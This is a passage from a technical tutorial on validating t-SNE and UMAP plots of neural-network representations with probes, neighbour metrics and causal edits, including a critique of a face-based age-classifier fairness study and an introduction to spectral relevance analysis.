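| Distance within a cluster | Very close dots may be neighbours and are worth comparing | That position inside the cluster follows any property of the inputs |
| Distance between clusters | Nothing without a check against the full representation | That the nearer of two clusters is the more similar one |
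| Outlier | The input is worth inspecting | How unusual it is, or that inputs inside a cluster are normal |

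## Checking a t-SNE map against the full representation

Researchers often judge a network by how well the classes separate in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. The usual reasoning is that a network that has learned the right features should put different kinds of input in different places. Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list 45 articles that plot a network's representations in this way. They also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on the MNIST digits and showed their coworkers plots of the last convolutional layer from four versions of the network. Three versions classified more than 90% of the digits correctly, and the fourth only about 70%. The coworkers picked out the weakest version about half the time.

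Guessing would give 25%, so the participants probably saw something in the maps. How much is unclear, because the test was informal and Draganov and Dohn don't state how many people took part. If five out of ten were right, guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time; for ten out of twenty, the figure is 1.4%. Even so, half the answers were wrong, although the accuracies differed by about 20 percentage points. The maps may not be the only reason, because accuracy also depends on the layers after the plotted one. The weak network may have separated the digits well at that layer but used the separation poorly afterward. A classifier trained on the layer's output would show how well the digits were separated there.

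Nobody knows how often people misread such plots in published work. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite a dimensionality reduction method. They then read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business closely. They call misinterpretation common but give no rate. Of the 71 papers, 46 used the plots to compare clusters, and 34 used them to interpret whole regions or axes. Both uses are risky with t-SNE, but most of the plots came from PCA, whose axes and large distances are meaningful.

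Cashman and colleagues describe mistakes that include comparing distances between clusters in maps that do not preserve those distances, treating the four quadrants of a plot as four groups, and running statistical tests on the reduced data. In the most common workflow, researchers took visible separation in the plot as confirmation that some measurements distinguish known groups. To test this, Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full data, since a plot always loses some information.

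### Sentence properties without visible clusters

In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) compared t-SNE maps with classifiers. They took sentence representations of 768 numbers from the layers of several language models, including BERT, and trained classifiers, called probes, to distinguish, for example, complex sentences from simple ones. Some probes had high accuracy even though the t-SNE map of the same BERT representations showed no clusters. Someone who saw only the map could wrongly conclude that BERT does not represent the property.

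They also deliberately produced the opposite error. A map of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences showed no clusters. They found the two sentences with different labels that were farthest apart, then kept the sentences closest to the one that shared their label and those farthest from the other. The new map, with half the original sentences, showed a cluster for each label. Yet a probe trained on all the sentences had reached only 58% at this layer, less than the 66% reached by a classifier given only which words each sentence contained.

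A probe trained on the selected half would probably have done well too, because inputs in clear clusters are easy to classify. The checks below therefore need all the inputs or a random sample.

### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

The simplest check is to count how often an input's nearest neighbour has the same label. If $c_i$ is the label of input $i$ and $\text{nn}(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, the accuracy is

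$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[c_{\text{nn}(i)} = c_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. The analyst computes it once from the full representations and once from the positions on the map, with the same inputs and, for the full representations, the distance measure that t-SNE used.

If the accuracy is 90% in the full space but 60% on the map, the map mixes classes that the representation separates. If the accuracy is higher on the map, the map exaggerates the separation. Calculating the accuracy again after PCA but before t-SNE shows which step caused the difference.

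A high accuracy can mean very little when the classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the inputs are cats and the neighbours are random, the labels still match about 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Reporting the accuracy for each class avoids this problem.

### Probes and shuffled labels

A probe can find information that nearest neighbours miss, because it can learn to ignore most of the representation. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation and chooses a class according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Researchers often divide the inputs into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

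Only the test accuracy counts, because with 1,000 photographs and 2,048 numbers for each, a probe has more weights than photographs and can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Training the probe again on randomly shuffled labels shows how well it does when there is nothing to find. On 200 test images with two equal classes, chance alone can give an accuracy of about 43% to 57%. The test accuracy with the real labels should be higher than in all of, say, 20 shuffled runs.

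Cashman and colleagues read a study of 42 turmeric samples in which PCA did not separate three species but a method that uses the labels did. The second method may have found a real difference that PCA missed, but with so few samples it could also have produced the separation from noise. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the method is a quick way to check.

How the analyst shuffles the labels matters when several inputs come from one source. In the melanoma study, each slide supplied 20 patches. If patches from one slide are in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to identify the slide and predict its label. Giving each whole slide a random label reveals this, because the accuracy stays above 50%. Shuffling the labels patch by patch would not, because it breaks the link between slide and label. Keeping all the patches from a slide on the same side of the split prevents the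 problem.

Shuffling cannot show that the probe has found the intended property. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. The probes for ambiguity were better than chance but no better than this baseline. The probes for complexity beat it, but the complex English sentences averaged 24.8 words and the simple ones 14.0, so those probes may have detected length. A probe given only the sentence length would be a useful further baseline.

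A low accuracy can also mislead. In one grammar task, accuracy fell suddenly at BERT's fifth layer when the probe used the token that summarizes the sentence. The numbers in that representation were unusually small on average, and Bhattacharya and colleagues think this made the probe harder to train. Rescaling each number to a standard deviation of 1 before training guards against this problem.

### Silhouette scores in both spaces

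t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong, so the analyst should compute the silhouette score both in the full representation and on the map. If the score is 0.05 in the full representation and 0.60 on the map, the analyst should use the 0.05 to judge whether the network keeps the classes far apart.

The silhouette score assumes that each label forms one cluster. If the network represents black cats and ginger cats as two tight groups with dogs between them, the label "cat" gets a poor score even though every cat's nearest neighbour is a cat.

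### Trustworthiness and continuity

The checks so far depend on the labels. Trustworthiness and continuity instead measure whether the map keeps each point's $k$ nearest neighbours, whatever their labels. Let $U_i$ be the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the map but not in the full space, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ among $i$'s neighbours in the full space. Trustworthiness is

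$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k).$$

Trustworthiness falls when the map places distant inputs side by side, as t-SNE does when it pulls outliers into a cluster. Continuity swaps the roles of the two spaces. It sums over the true neighbours that are missing from the map's $k$ nearest, using their ranks on the map. It falls when the map separates true neighbours, as when t-SNE breaks a line into pieces. The formula applies when $k$ is less than half of $n$, the number of inputs.

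Both measures equal 1 for a perfect map and are around 0.5 for randomly placed dots, so values near 1 are less impressive than they look. Suppose there are 1,000 points, $k$ is 10, and three of each point's ten map neighbours are wrong, each with a true rank of 60. The penalties add up to $1{,}000 \times 3 \times 50 = 150{,}000$, but the trustworthiness is still 0.985. It helps to also report the share of neighbours that the map keeps, which is 70% here.

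Averages also hide local faults. If t-SNE breaks a line of 2,000 points in one place, only about ten points lose any of their ten nearest neighbours, so continuity barely changes. Colouring each dot by the share of its neighbours that the map preserves makes the break visible.

These calculations are worth doing for each new dataset. Bergam and colleagues cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who found that t-SNE and UMAP often misrepresent neighbourhoods in single-cell data. Draganov and Dohn used a stricter measure, which counts how often a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is the same input in both spaces. Agreement fell steadily as $k$ increased.

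### Other seeds, settings and inputs

A pattern should count as a finding about the network only if it recurs across t-SNE runs. A reasonable minimum is five random seeds at each of three perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100, chosen without using the labels. Some of the runs should start from random positions instead of PCA. The analyst then checks whether the groups of interest keep the same members across runs, ignoring their positions on the map.

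Exaggeration is also worth varying. *Cluster and then Embed* describes how smaller values give more separate clusters and preserve more nearest neighbours, while larger values emphasise connections between clusters.

Small changes to the inputs can affect the map as much as the settings do. Draganov and Dohn added 10 or 20 points to a rolled-up sheet of data without altering its shape, and the UMAP map changed considerably while the PCA plot did not. When they added a line of points at right angles to a flat sheet, which does alter the shape, the UMAP map stayed much the same. An easy test of whether a map is unstable under small input changes is to leave out a random tenth of the inputs and repeat the map.

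### Untrained networks and held-out data

Images with very different pixels usually have different representations even in a network with random weights, so some separation can exist before training. In Birchfield's plots of cats and automobiles, nearest-neighbour accuracy is 28 percentage points above chance, and training accounts for only about 16 of those points.

For this baseline, the analyst keeps the network's architecture, replaces all the trained weights with random ones, and repeats the map and the other checks at the same layer with the same inputs. Random copies differ, so several are better than one. If a probe reaches 85% on the trained network and 84% on the untrained copies, the information is present, but the result gives no reason to think the network learned to represent it.

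The map should show inputs that the network did not train on, and the probe's test set must also exclude the inputs used to train the probe. An analyst with 1,000 images that the network did not train on can meet both conditions by splitting them into training and test sets for the probe. Repeating the checks on the network's training images shows how much of the separation is limited to those images.

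### Precision and recall before the map exists

When expected clusters are missing from a map, the cause may be the affinities or the placement of the dots. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate the two by checking the affinities before t-SNE places any dots. They treat each affinity as a link between two points and keep the strongest links, which together make up 90% of the total weight.

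A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} p_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in S_i} p_{ij} + \sum_{j \in D_i} p_{ij}},$$

where $S_i$ contains the linked points with the same label and $D_i$ those with a different one. Recall measures whether a class holds together. In the strict version, it is the share of all other points in the class that have a direct link to point $i$. The loose version counts a point as missing only if no chain of links within the class leads to it. A setting between 0 and 1 blends the two.

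van der Hoorn and colleagues demonstrate this on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision is perfect but recall is very low, and the map breaks each cluster into many small ones. Loose recall reaches 1 at a perplexity of 5, and strict recall reaches 0.68 at 37 and 1 at 68. Beyond that, links between clusters appear, and precision falls to 0.92 at 80 and 0.37 at 149. The last value is close to the 0.33 that each point would get from equal links to all 149 others.

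When a map is poor but precision and recall are high, the scores suggest that the placement is at fault. In a set of 19,029 brain nerve fibres, one UMAP map split a bundle in two and placed another bundle between the parts. Recall for the split bundle was very high, meaning that links connected the whole bundle. A second run with the same settings kept it in one piece. The second run also had a better silhouette score on the map, but that score could not show that the split was an artefact.

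Low precision suggests that the labels do not match the groups in the data, at least at that perplexity. For 735 recordings of six human activities, most of the confusion was among three of the classes and between two others. The map accordingly showed about three groups instead of six.

The method can also be used to choose a perplexity, by maximising a score that combines precision and recall. For the nerve fibres, this gave 606 instead of the default of 30. One class needed 1,331 to form a single cluster, but at 4,609 several other classes were no longer well separated, so no single value suited every class. Choosing the perplexity this way is useful for drawing known groups, but it uses the labels, so an auditor who wants to know whether a network separates two classes should fix the perplexity before computing precision and recall.

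### The k* distribution

In *k\* Distribution*, Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas (2023) don't use a map. For each input, they go through its neighbours in the full representation, from nearest to farthest, until one has a different label. That neighbour's rank is the input's k\* value, so k\* is 1 if the nearest neighbour has a different label. Dividing k\* by the number of inputs in the class makes classes of different sizes comparable, and a plot of all the values for a class shows how it is arranged.

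Kotyan and colleagues classify the plots by skewness, a measure of asymmetry. A skewness above 0.5 means the values are mostly low and indicates a "fractured" class, broken into pieces with other classes in between. A skewness below −0.5 means the values are mostly high and indicates a "clustered" class. They call anything between these cut-offs "overlapped".

The cut-offs can fail for simple cases. Suppose a class of 80 images forms two tight groups of 60 and 20, with other classes between them. The k* values are $60/80 = 0.75$ for the larger group and $20/80 = 0.25$ for the smaller one. The skewness is about −1.15, so the rule classifies the class as "clustered" even though it is split in two. Plotting the values shows the two peaks. The measure also discards distances. Kotyan and colleagues warn that it does not indicate accuracy, because a network can classify a fractured class correctly.

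### An invented example in which map and probe disagree

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 held-out photographs of cats, half taken indoors and half outdoors, and wants to know whether a network represents the setting. The network represents each photograph with 2,048 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The indoor and outdoor averages differ by 3 in one direction and are equal in all the others.

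| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy on the map | 52% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the full space | 55% |
| Silhouette score, in both spaces | 0.00 |
| Probe, test accuracy | 85% |
| Probe with shuffled labels, 20 runs | 47% to 53% |
| Probe on an untrained copy | 60% |

The t-SNE map shows one cloud with the two colours mixed throughout. The average squared distance is 4,096 between photographs with the same setting and 4,105 between photographs with different settings. This difference of 9 is negligible because the squared distances typically vary by about 128, so the neighbours of an indoor photograph are almost as likely to be outdoor ones. However, the indoor and outdoor averages are three standard deviations apart along the one informative direction, and a cut halfway between them would classify 93% of the photographs correctly. The probe reaches only 85% because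 it estimates that direction from 800 photographs.

The map is accurate about neighbours, so trying other perplexities would not help much. If the nearest-neighbour accuracy had been 90% in the full space and 52% on the map, the map would have been inaccurate. The mixed colours do not show that the network fails to represent the setting.

### Changing the representation to test use

The probe in the example shows that the representation contains information about the setting, but not that the network uses it. The same is true of a probe for a person's gender in a network that estimates age.

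To test use, the analyst changes the information inside the network and observes the output. Let $u$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the average of $u \cdot h$ over all the photographs. Replacing each representation $h$ by

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - m)\,u$$

gives every photograph the same value along $u$ and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The analyst then feeds $h'$ into the rest of the network. If only a final layer $y = w \cdot h + b$ remains, the score changes by

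$$y(h') - y(h) = -(u \cdot h - m)(w \cdot u).$$

If $w \cdot u$ is zero, the change doesn't affect the score. If instead $w \cdot u = 0.8$ and the outdoor photographs average 1.5 above $m$ along $u$, the change lowers their scores by 1.2 on average. With equal numbers of indoor and outdoor photographs, it raises the indoor scores by the same average amount.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is to move the representations by the same amounts along random directions, which shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. The second is to train a new probe on the changed representations, which shows whether the information is gone. In the example, some would remain because the first probe found the direction only roughly, so the analyst would have to remove the new probe's direction too and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. Before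 that point, an unchanged output may only mean that the network uses the remaining information about the setting.

A changed output is not conclusive either. If most of the long-haired cats were indoors, the probe's direction may partly represent coat length, and the network may be using coat length instead of the setting. Training the probe on photographs with the same mix of coats in both settings reduces this risk. The changed representations may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces. Replacing the backgrounds in the photographs themselves tests the whole network, although the edits can introduce artifacts.

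## Worked example: comparing men and women in an age classifier

In their 2021 study of face classification, Franco and colleagues used averaged maps and t-SNE plots as evidence about fairness. They trained a network to predict whether the person in a photograph is at least 30. They then trained a second version with a penalty meant to remove differences between its representations of men and women, and compared the pictures from the two. The study is still a useful example of method because it pairs each picture with a number.

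### The photographs and the networks

The photographs come from FairFace, a collection of about 98,000 faces from Flickr with labels for age range and perceived gender. The main network is a VGG-16 already trained on another collection of faces. Franco and colleagues kept its early layers fixed and trained the last convolutional layer and everything after it on 20,000 FairFace images. The network represents each face with 25,088 numbers, one for each of 512 channels at each position on a 7 by 7 grid.

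They also wanted a network that could learn from encrypted photographs. The encryption allows only additions and multiplications, and 1,000 faces need about 30 GB of memory even when each face is reduced to 32 numbers. They therefore used a smaller network that starts from a fixed list of 32 numbers per face and learns only two layers, one with 16 numbers and one with two outputs. They trained it on 1,000 images, and the results were similar with and without encryption.

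### Demographic parity

Franco and colleagues define fairness as demographic parity, which requires the predictions to be independent of gender. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the network predicts that face $x$ is 30 or older, and 0 otherwise. With $M$ for the men in the test set and $W$ for the women, the parity gap is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}h(x)-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}h(x)\right|.$$

A gap of zero means the network classifies the same share of men and women as 30 or older. This is an odd requirement for FairFace, because a larger share of its men are in that age group. By Franco and colleagues' label counts, 26,587 of 51,778 men (51.3%) are 30 or older, compared with 18,174 of 45,920 women (39.6%). A network that made no mistakes would therefore have a parity gap of 0.12. To reach zero with the fewest mistakes, it would have to misclassify about 5,400 women under 30, which would lower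 its accuracy to 94.5%.

Franco and colleagues promise fairness without loss of accuracy in the abstract, but they report in the results section that a stronger penalty lowered both the parity gap and the accuracy. They attribute the lost accuracy to biases in the data. Some of the loss may instead arise because demographic parity conflicts with the actual ages in the collection. They mention another common measure, equal opportunity, as a possible extension. It compares the shares of men and women aged 30 or older whom the network classifies correctly, so a network without mistakes would satisfy it. The choice of measure also matters for interpreting a mean map or a t-SNE plot, because the difference of 0.12 can make men and women look different in either one even if the network treats a man and a woman of the same age alike.

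### The penalty on group means

If a representation $r(x)$ had exactly the same distribution for men and women, any classifier trained on it would satisfy demographic parity. That condition is hard to impose during training, so Franco and colleagues penalised only the difference between the two groups' mean representations,

$$\delta=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}r(x)-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x\in W}r(x),$$

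where $M$ and $W$ now refer to training images. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times a penalty that grows with the length of $\delta$. At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty. In the large network, the penalty applies to the last convolutional layer, and in the small one to the layer with 16 numbers.

Men and women can have the same mean representation but different distributions. Suppose the representation is a single number, −1 for half the men, +1 for the other half and 0 for all the women. Both means are zero, so the penalty is zero, but the number is enough to tell every man from every woman. A network that predicts "30 or older" whenever the number exceeds 0.5 would do so for half the men and none of the women, a parity gap of 0.5. If the rest of the network is linear, equal means guarantee that men and women have the same average score, but not that equal shares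 of them score above the threshold.

Training can also lower this penalty without mixing the groups. Dividing the whole representation by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes $\delta$ ten times shorter. The length of $\delta$ is therefore informative only relative to the spread within each group.

Franco and colleagues point out that even a very large $\lambda$ does not guarantee fairness on new data, because the penalty uses the training images. They rightly measured the parity gap on 10,000 test images. But they also used the test results to choose which $\lambda$ to show in the t-SNE figure, so the chosen version probably looks slightly better than it is. With 10,000 images the gap has a standard error of about 0.01, so this bias matters mainly when comparing gaps close to zero. Choosing $\lambda$ on a separate set of images would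 avoid it.

### Mean maps and the Frobenius distance

For the averaged maps, Franco and colleagues used 50,000 frontal faces, which are roughly in register, from a different collection, Diversity in Faces. They computed a Grad-CAM map of the last convolutional layer for each photograph and averaged the maps separately for men and women. They then measured the difference between the two means $\bar M_m$ and $\bar M_w$ with the Frobenius distance,

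$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\bar M_m(i,j)-\bar M_w(i,j)\big)^2}.$$

They report that the penalty brought the mean maps closer together, and conclude that it reduced the networks' "discriminatory attention mechanism".

One problem is that $D$ depends on how bright the maps are. Suppose that a map has only two cells. The table compares a network with one whose maps have the same pattern at half the brightness:

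| | Men's mean | Women's mean | $D$ | $D$ after dividing each mean by its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Same pattern, half as bright | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.41 | 0.47 |

The distance halves even though men's and women's maps differ in the same way as before. A penalty could cause this by making the network's scores less extreme, since smaller scores often go with smaller gradients and fainter maps. The article does not describe rescaling the maps, so the reported fall in $D$ may come partly or wholly from a change in brightness. Anyone repeating the analysis should check the published code for a rescaling step and report the distance before and after dividing by the sums.

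$D$ also grows with the number of cells. Enlarging a map from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 cells makes $D$ about 16 times larger, so distances are comparable only between maps on the same grid. Even on the same grid, the large and small networks may produce scores on different scales, so their raw distances should not be compared.

A difference in age between the men and the women can also separate their mean maps. Franco, Navarin and colleagues (2021) describe individual maps in *Deep Fair Models for Complex Data*, a companion paper on the same task. A bright eye region indicates a prediction of under 30, and bright skin below the nose, on the cheeks and around the mouth indicates 30 or older. Suppose every map follows this rule, with the value 1 at the mouth for older faces and at the eyes for younger ones, whatever the person's gender. With FairFace's age mix and a network that makes no mistakes,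 the men's mean map is 0.51 at the mouth and 0.49 at the eyes, and the women's is 0.40 and 0.60. The distance between the two mean maps is 0.17, even though a man and a woman of the same age have identical maps.

If the penalty then makes the network classify equal shares of men and women as older, the distance in this example falls to zero. The mean maps would only have shown the parity gap again and added no information about which parts of the image the network uses. An analyst can rule this out by comparing men and women within the same predicted class. Franco and colleagues suggest "all the men older than 30" as a possible group for averaging, but they report the distance only for all men against all women. They also don't state whether the averaged maps explain one fixed class or whichever class the network predicted.

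Chance alone also keeps $D$ above zero. If the values in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.2, two random groups of 25,000 faces are about 0.025 apart on a 14 by 14 grid. Shuffling the gender labels would show how large the chance distance is for these maps. But with 50,000 faces, almost any difference is larger than chance would produce, and differences between training runs are likely to matter more. Retraining each version from several random starting points would show whether the penalty lowers $D$ consistently.

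### What the single maps add

Franco and colleagues also show maps for four people: a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman. They conclude that the penalty restricts the network's "receptive field" to regions specific to each class. But a receptive field is the part of the image that can affect a given unit, and it is fixed by the architecture, not the penalty. The penalty can affect which regions are bright in a Grad-CAM map, though four examples don't show how often this happens.

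The small network allows a more precise interpretation because its convolutional layers are the same with and without the penalty. If a photograph's map differs between the two versions, they are combining the same features differently.

A map that marks the lower face is also ambiguous. *Deep Fair Models for Complex Data* suggests that wrinkles or a beard make this region informative about age. Wrinkles occur in both sexes, but a network can use beards as a cue almost only for men. The map is bright around the mouth whether the network relies on wrinkles or beards. An auditor can tell which by editing beards out of photographs of men and measuring how much the age score changes, or by hiding the lower face in men and women of the same age and comparing how much the score falls.

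Mape, Lucero and Sy relate heat maps more closely to errors. Their method, BiasX, combines facial landmarks with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to calculate how much individual facial features contribute to mistakes in gender classification. Named features are easier to interpret than a single distance between two mean maps, though the scores still depend on the heat maps being faithful.

### Selecting features with the age labels

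For the large network, Franco and colleagues kept about 450 of the 25,088 numbers per face, reduced those to 50 principal components, and then used t-SNE to plot 3,000 random test faces in two dimensions. For the small network, they ran t-SNE directly on the 16 numbers.

To choose the 450 numbers, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict age. Its training minimises

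$$\text{prediction error}+c\sum_j|w_j|,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of number $j$ and $c$ sets the strength of the second term. This term pushes weights to exactly zero unless they help enough with the prediction. The classifier reached an accuracy above 80%, and the analysis kept only the numbers with nonzero weights.

This step can remove information about gender. Suppose that one number in the representation depends only on age and another only on gender. The second number doesn't help predict age, so its weight in the age classifier is zero. A t-SNE map of what remains shows men and women completely mixed, although the full representation identifies gender perfectly.

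Without the penalty, men and women formed separate clusters in the large network's map. Because the selection did not use the gender labels, this is fairly good evidence that some of the numbers that help predict age also distinguish men from women. With the penalty, the groups were mixed, but this is weak evidence that information about gender was gone, since it could remain in the roughly 24,600 numbers that the analysis discarded.

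The selected numbers may be the relevant ones for someone auditing only the age classifier. But Franco and colleagues conclude more broadly that the penalty made it harder to tell men from women by their position in the representation. Supporting that claim requires a map or a probe of all 25,088 numbers. They considered these too many for t-SNE, but PCA could have reduced them to 50 components without using any labels.

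The selection may also differ between the two versions of the network. When two numbers contain similar information about age, the classifier can keep either one and drop the other. If Franco and colleagues ran the selection separately for each version, part of the difference between the maps may come from the choice of numbers. Plotting both versions with the union of the two selections would be a simple check.

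Using the age labels would be a more serious problem if someone coloured the map by age. An analyst could start with 25,088 numbers that were all random noise and keep the 450 that differed most between the older and younger people among the same 3,000 faces. By a rough calculation, the two groups' means would still end up about two standard deviations apart. A clear separation by age in such a map would therefore be evidence about the network only if the selection used other faces, and the article doesn't state which faces it used.

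### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance

Franco and colleagues used a two-dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to measure how well the t-SNE maps mix men and women. In one dimension, this distance is the largest difference, over all possible cuts, between the shares of the two groups that lie below the cut. A common two-dimensional version draws a horizontal and a vertical line through each dot in turn, compares the groups' shares in each of the four quadrants, and takes the largest difference. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if a quadrant can contain all of one group and none of the other. It was lower with the penalty in both the large and the small network.

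Age affects this distance much as it affects the mean maps. If a t-SNE map placed all the younger faces on the left and the older ones on the right, with men and women evenly mixed on each side, the distance would be about 0.12 because more of the men are older. A penalty that made the network represent age less clearly could lower the distance by mixing the age groups. Comparing men and women within each age group would remove this effect.

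Even for the same representation, the distance also depends on where t-SNE places the clusters. In the earlier example of equal means, the men form two clusters and the women one. The distance is 0.5 if the map places all three in a row with the women in the middle, and 1 if it places both clusters of men on the same side of the women.

Even rotating the map can change the distance. Suppose that the men and women form two thin parallel strips. When the strips are horizontal, a horizontal line separates them and the distance is 1. After the map is rotated by 45 degrees, each quarter contains similar shares of both strips. If the rotated strips run from 0 to 1 on both axes with a vertical gap of 0.1, the distance is about 0.1. The t-SNE loss is the same for every rotation, so the algorithm does not favour the angle that separates them.

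Franco and colleagues don't give the perplexity, the starting positions or the seed. If they used the defaults of scikit-learn 0.24.2, the version they list, the maps started from random positions. Repeating each map with several seeds would show how much the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance varies when the network stays the same. Averaging the distance over many rotations would remove the effect of the angle but not the effect of the order of the clusters. Shuffling the gender labels would show how large a distance can arise by chance. With 3,000 faces, even the one-dimensional distance exceeds 0.05 by chance about one time in 20.

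### Other penalties and a direct test for gender

The companion papers fill some of these gaps. In *Learn and Visually Explain Deep Fair Models*, Franco, Oneto and Anguita (2021) test several penalties on FairFace and study where in the network to apply them. *Deep Fair Models for Complex Data* compares three penalties at three places in the network, for both gender and ethnicity. One penalty matches the means, and the other two compare whole distributions, which encryption had ruled out for the smaller network.

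One of them, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarities within and between the groups. With a similarity function $K$,

$$\text{MMD}=\operatorname{mean} K(m,m')+\operatorname{mean} K(w,w')-2\operatorname{mean} K(m,w),$$

where $m$ and $m'$ run over the men's representations and $w$ and $w'$ over the women's. Take the example with men at −1 and +1, women at 0, and $K(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. The average similarity is 0.57 among the men, 1 among the women and 0.61 between the groups, so the result is $0.57+1-1.21$, or about 0.35. The penalty on the means was zero for the same data. The improvement depends on the similarity function, because with $K(a,b)=ab$ the discrepancy is zero as well.

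The third penalty, the Sinkhorn divergence, approximates how far one group's points must move to match the other's. It can also detect the difference in this example, since every man's point has to move by 1. Although this penalty is stronger in theory, it can be harder to use in training. On the face data, Franco and colleagues found it the least effective of the three, especially at the last convolutional layer. The maximum mean discrepancy worked best, followed by matching the means.

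They also tested directly whether the representation contains information about gender by training the same kind of model to predict gender instead of age. Its accuracy fell as the penalty increased. The effect was clearest when the penalty applied to the last convolutional layer, from which the test took the representation, and weaker when it applied to later layers. This test gives much better evidence than mixed colours on a t-SNE map. The baseline accuracy is 53% if the test images have the same mix of men and women as FairFace, because a model that always answers "man" would reach that accuracy. The result also depends on the type of model used to predict gender. In the example of equal means, a model that makes one cut through the representation classifies 75% of people correctly if the groups are equal in size, while a model that can make two cuts classifies everyone correctly.

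The same paper repeats the mean maps with all three penalties and reports that each one reduced the Frobenius distance. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one penalty, but the maps come from the same collection of faces and the distance has the same weaknesses. For these maps, the authors state that they chose the $\lambda$ that gave the smallest parity gap while reducing accuracy by at most 5%.

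The paper's training formula is inconsistent with its examples, which matters for reproducing the results. The paper defines the training objective as $(1-\lambda)$ times the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but shows example maps for $\lambda=250$. At that value, the formula would multiply the prediction error by −249 and reward mistakes. The authors probably used the other study's formula, which adds $\lambda$ times the penalty to the full prediction error.

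A parity gap should be compared with the difference already in the data, as the social network of Marvel comic characters in *Deep Fair Models for Complex Data* shows. Good characters make up 65.0% of the women and 37.5% of the men, a difference of 0.27. Without a penalty, the neural network that predicted whether a character was good had a parity gap of 0.64, more than double the difference in the data. For the face networks, the corresponding baseline is 0.12. A larger gap would suggest that the network exaggerates the age difference between the men and women in FairFace, but a smaller gap would not by itself show that it treats men and women of the same age alike.

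### What the results support and what to test next

Each measurement in the 2021 face study supports a modest claim. The table lists these claims alongside broader ones and the tests the broader ones would need.

| Broader claim | What the results support | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty makes the age classifier fair | The parity gap on test images fell, as did accuracy | Compare error rates for men and women of the same age, over several retrained networks |
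| The network no longer attends to men and women differently | The overall mean maps became more alike in Frobenius distance | Rescale the maps, compare them within each predicted class, and hide the regions that differ |
| The representation no longer reveals gender | In the plotted features, men and women were more mixed | Train a nonlinear probe for gender on the full representation |
| Any classifier trained on this representation will be fair | Training penalised differences between the group means | Train classifiers for other tasks on the representation and measure their parity gaps |

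The small network's penalty applies only to its 16-number layer. The 32 numbers before that layer are the same with and without the penalty, so they contain just as much information about gender, and the penalty does not protect someone who reuses them for another task. The network still needs a probe on both layers to show how much of that information the penalty removed.

Whether the age classifier uses gender is a separate question. Shifting the representation along a probe's direction, as with the indoor and outdoor cats, is a less suitable test here because the penalty brings the group means together. In the example with men at −1 and +1, no single shift turns men into women. Changes to the photographs are easier to interpret. For example, one can add or remove a beard while keeping the wrinkles, and measure the effect on the age score with and without the penalty.

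## Using both pictures to look for shortcuts

An averaged map blends all the ways in which a network recognises a class, and a t-SNE plot groups images without showing what they have in common. An auditor looking for shortcuts can combine the two by sorting the heat maps into groups and examining each group separately:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Cluster the maps, or the features that the maps mark.
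3. Lay the clusters out in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP.
4. Inspect odd clusters, with the original images next to the maps.
5. Change the suspicious feature in the images and check whether the output changes.

The first four steps only identify suspected shortcuts. GAM also clusters explanations, but to summarise a network, whereas an auditor here is looking for clusters that shouldn't exist.

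### Spectral relevance analysis

The best-known version is spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied it to two image classifiers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One classifier was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patterns of edges in eight areas of the image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

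SpRAy computes the heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and adds up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. It then links each map to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images, or about six for 300 images. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $d_i$ be the number of links of map $i$. With $W$ for the matrix of links and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of the $d_i$, the method computes the eigenvalues of

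$$L = D - W.$$

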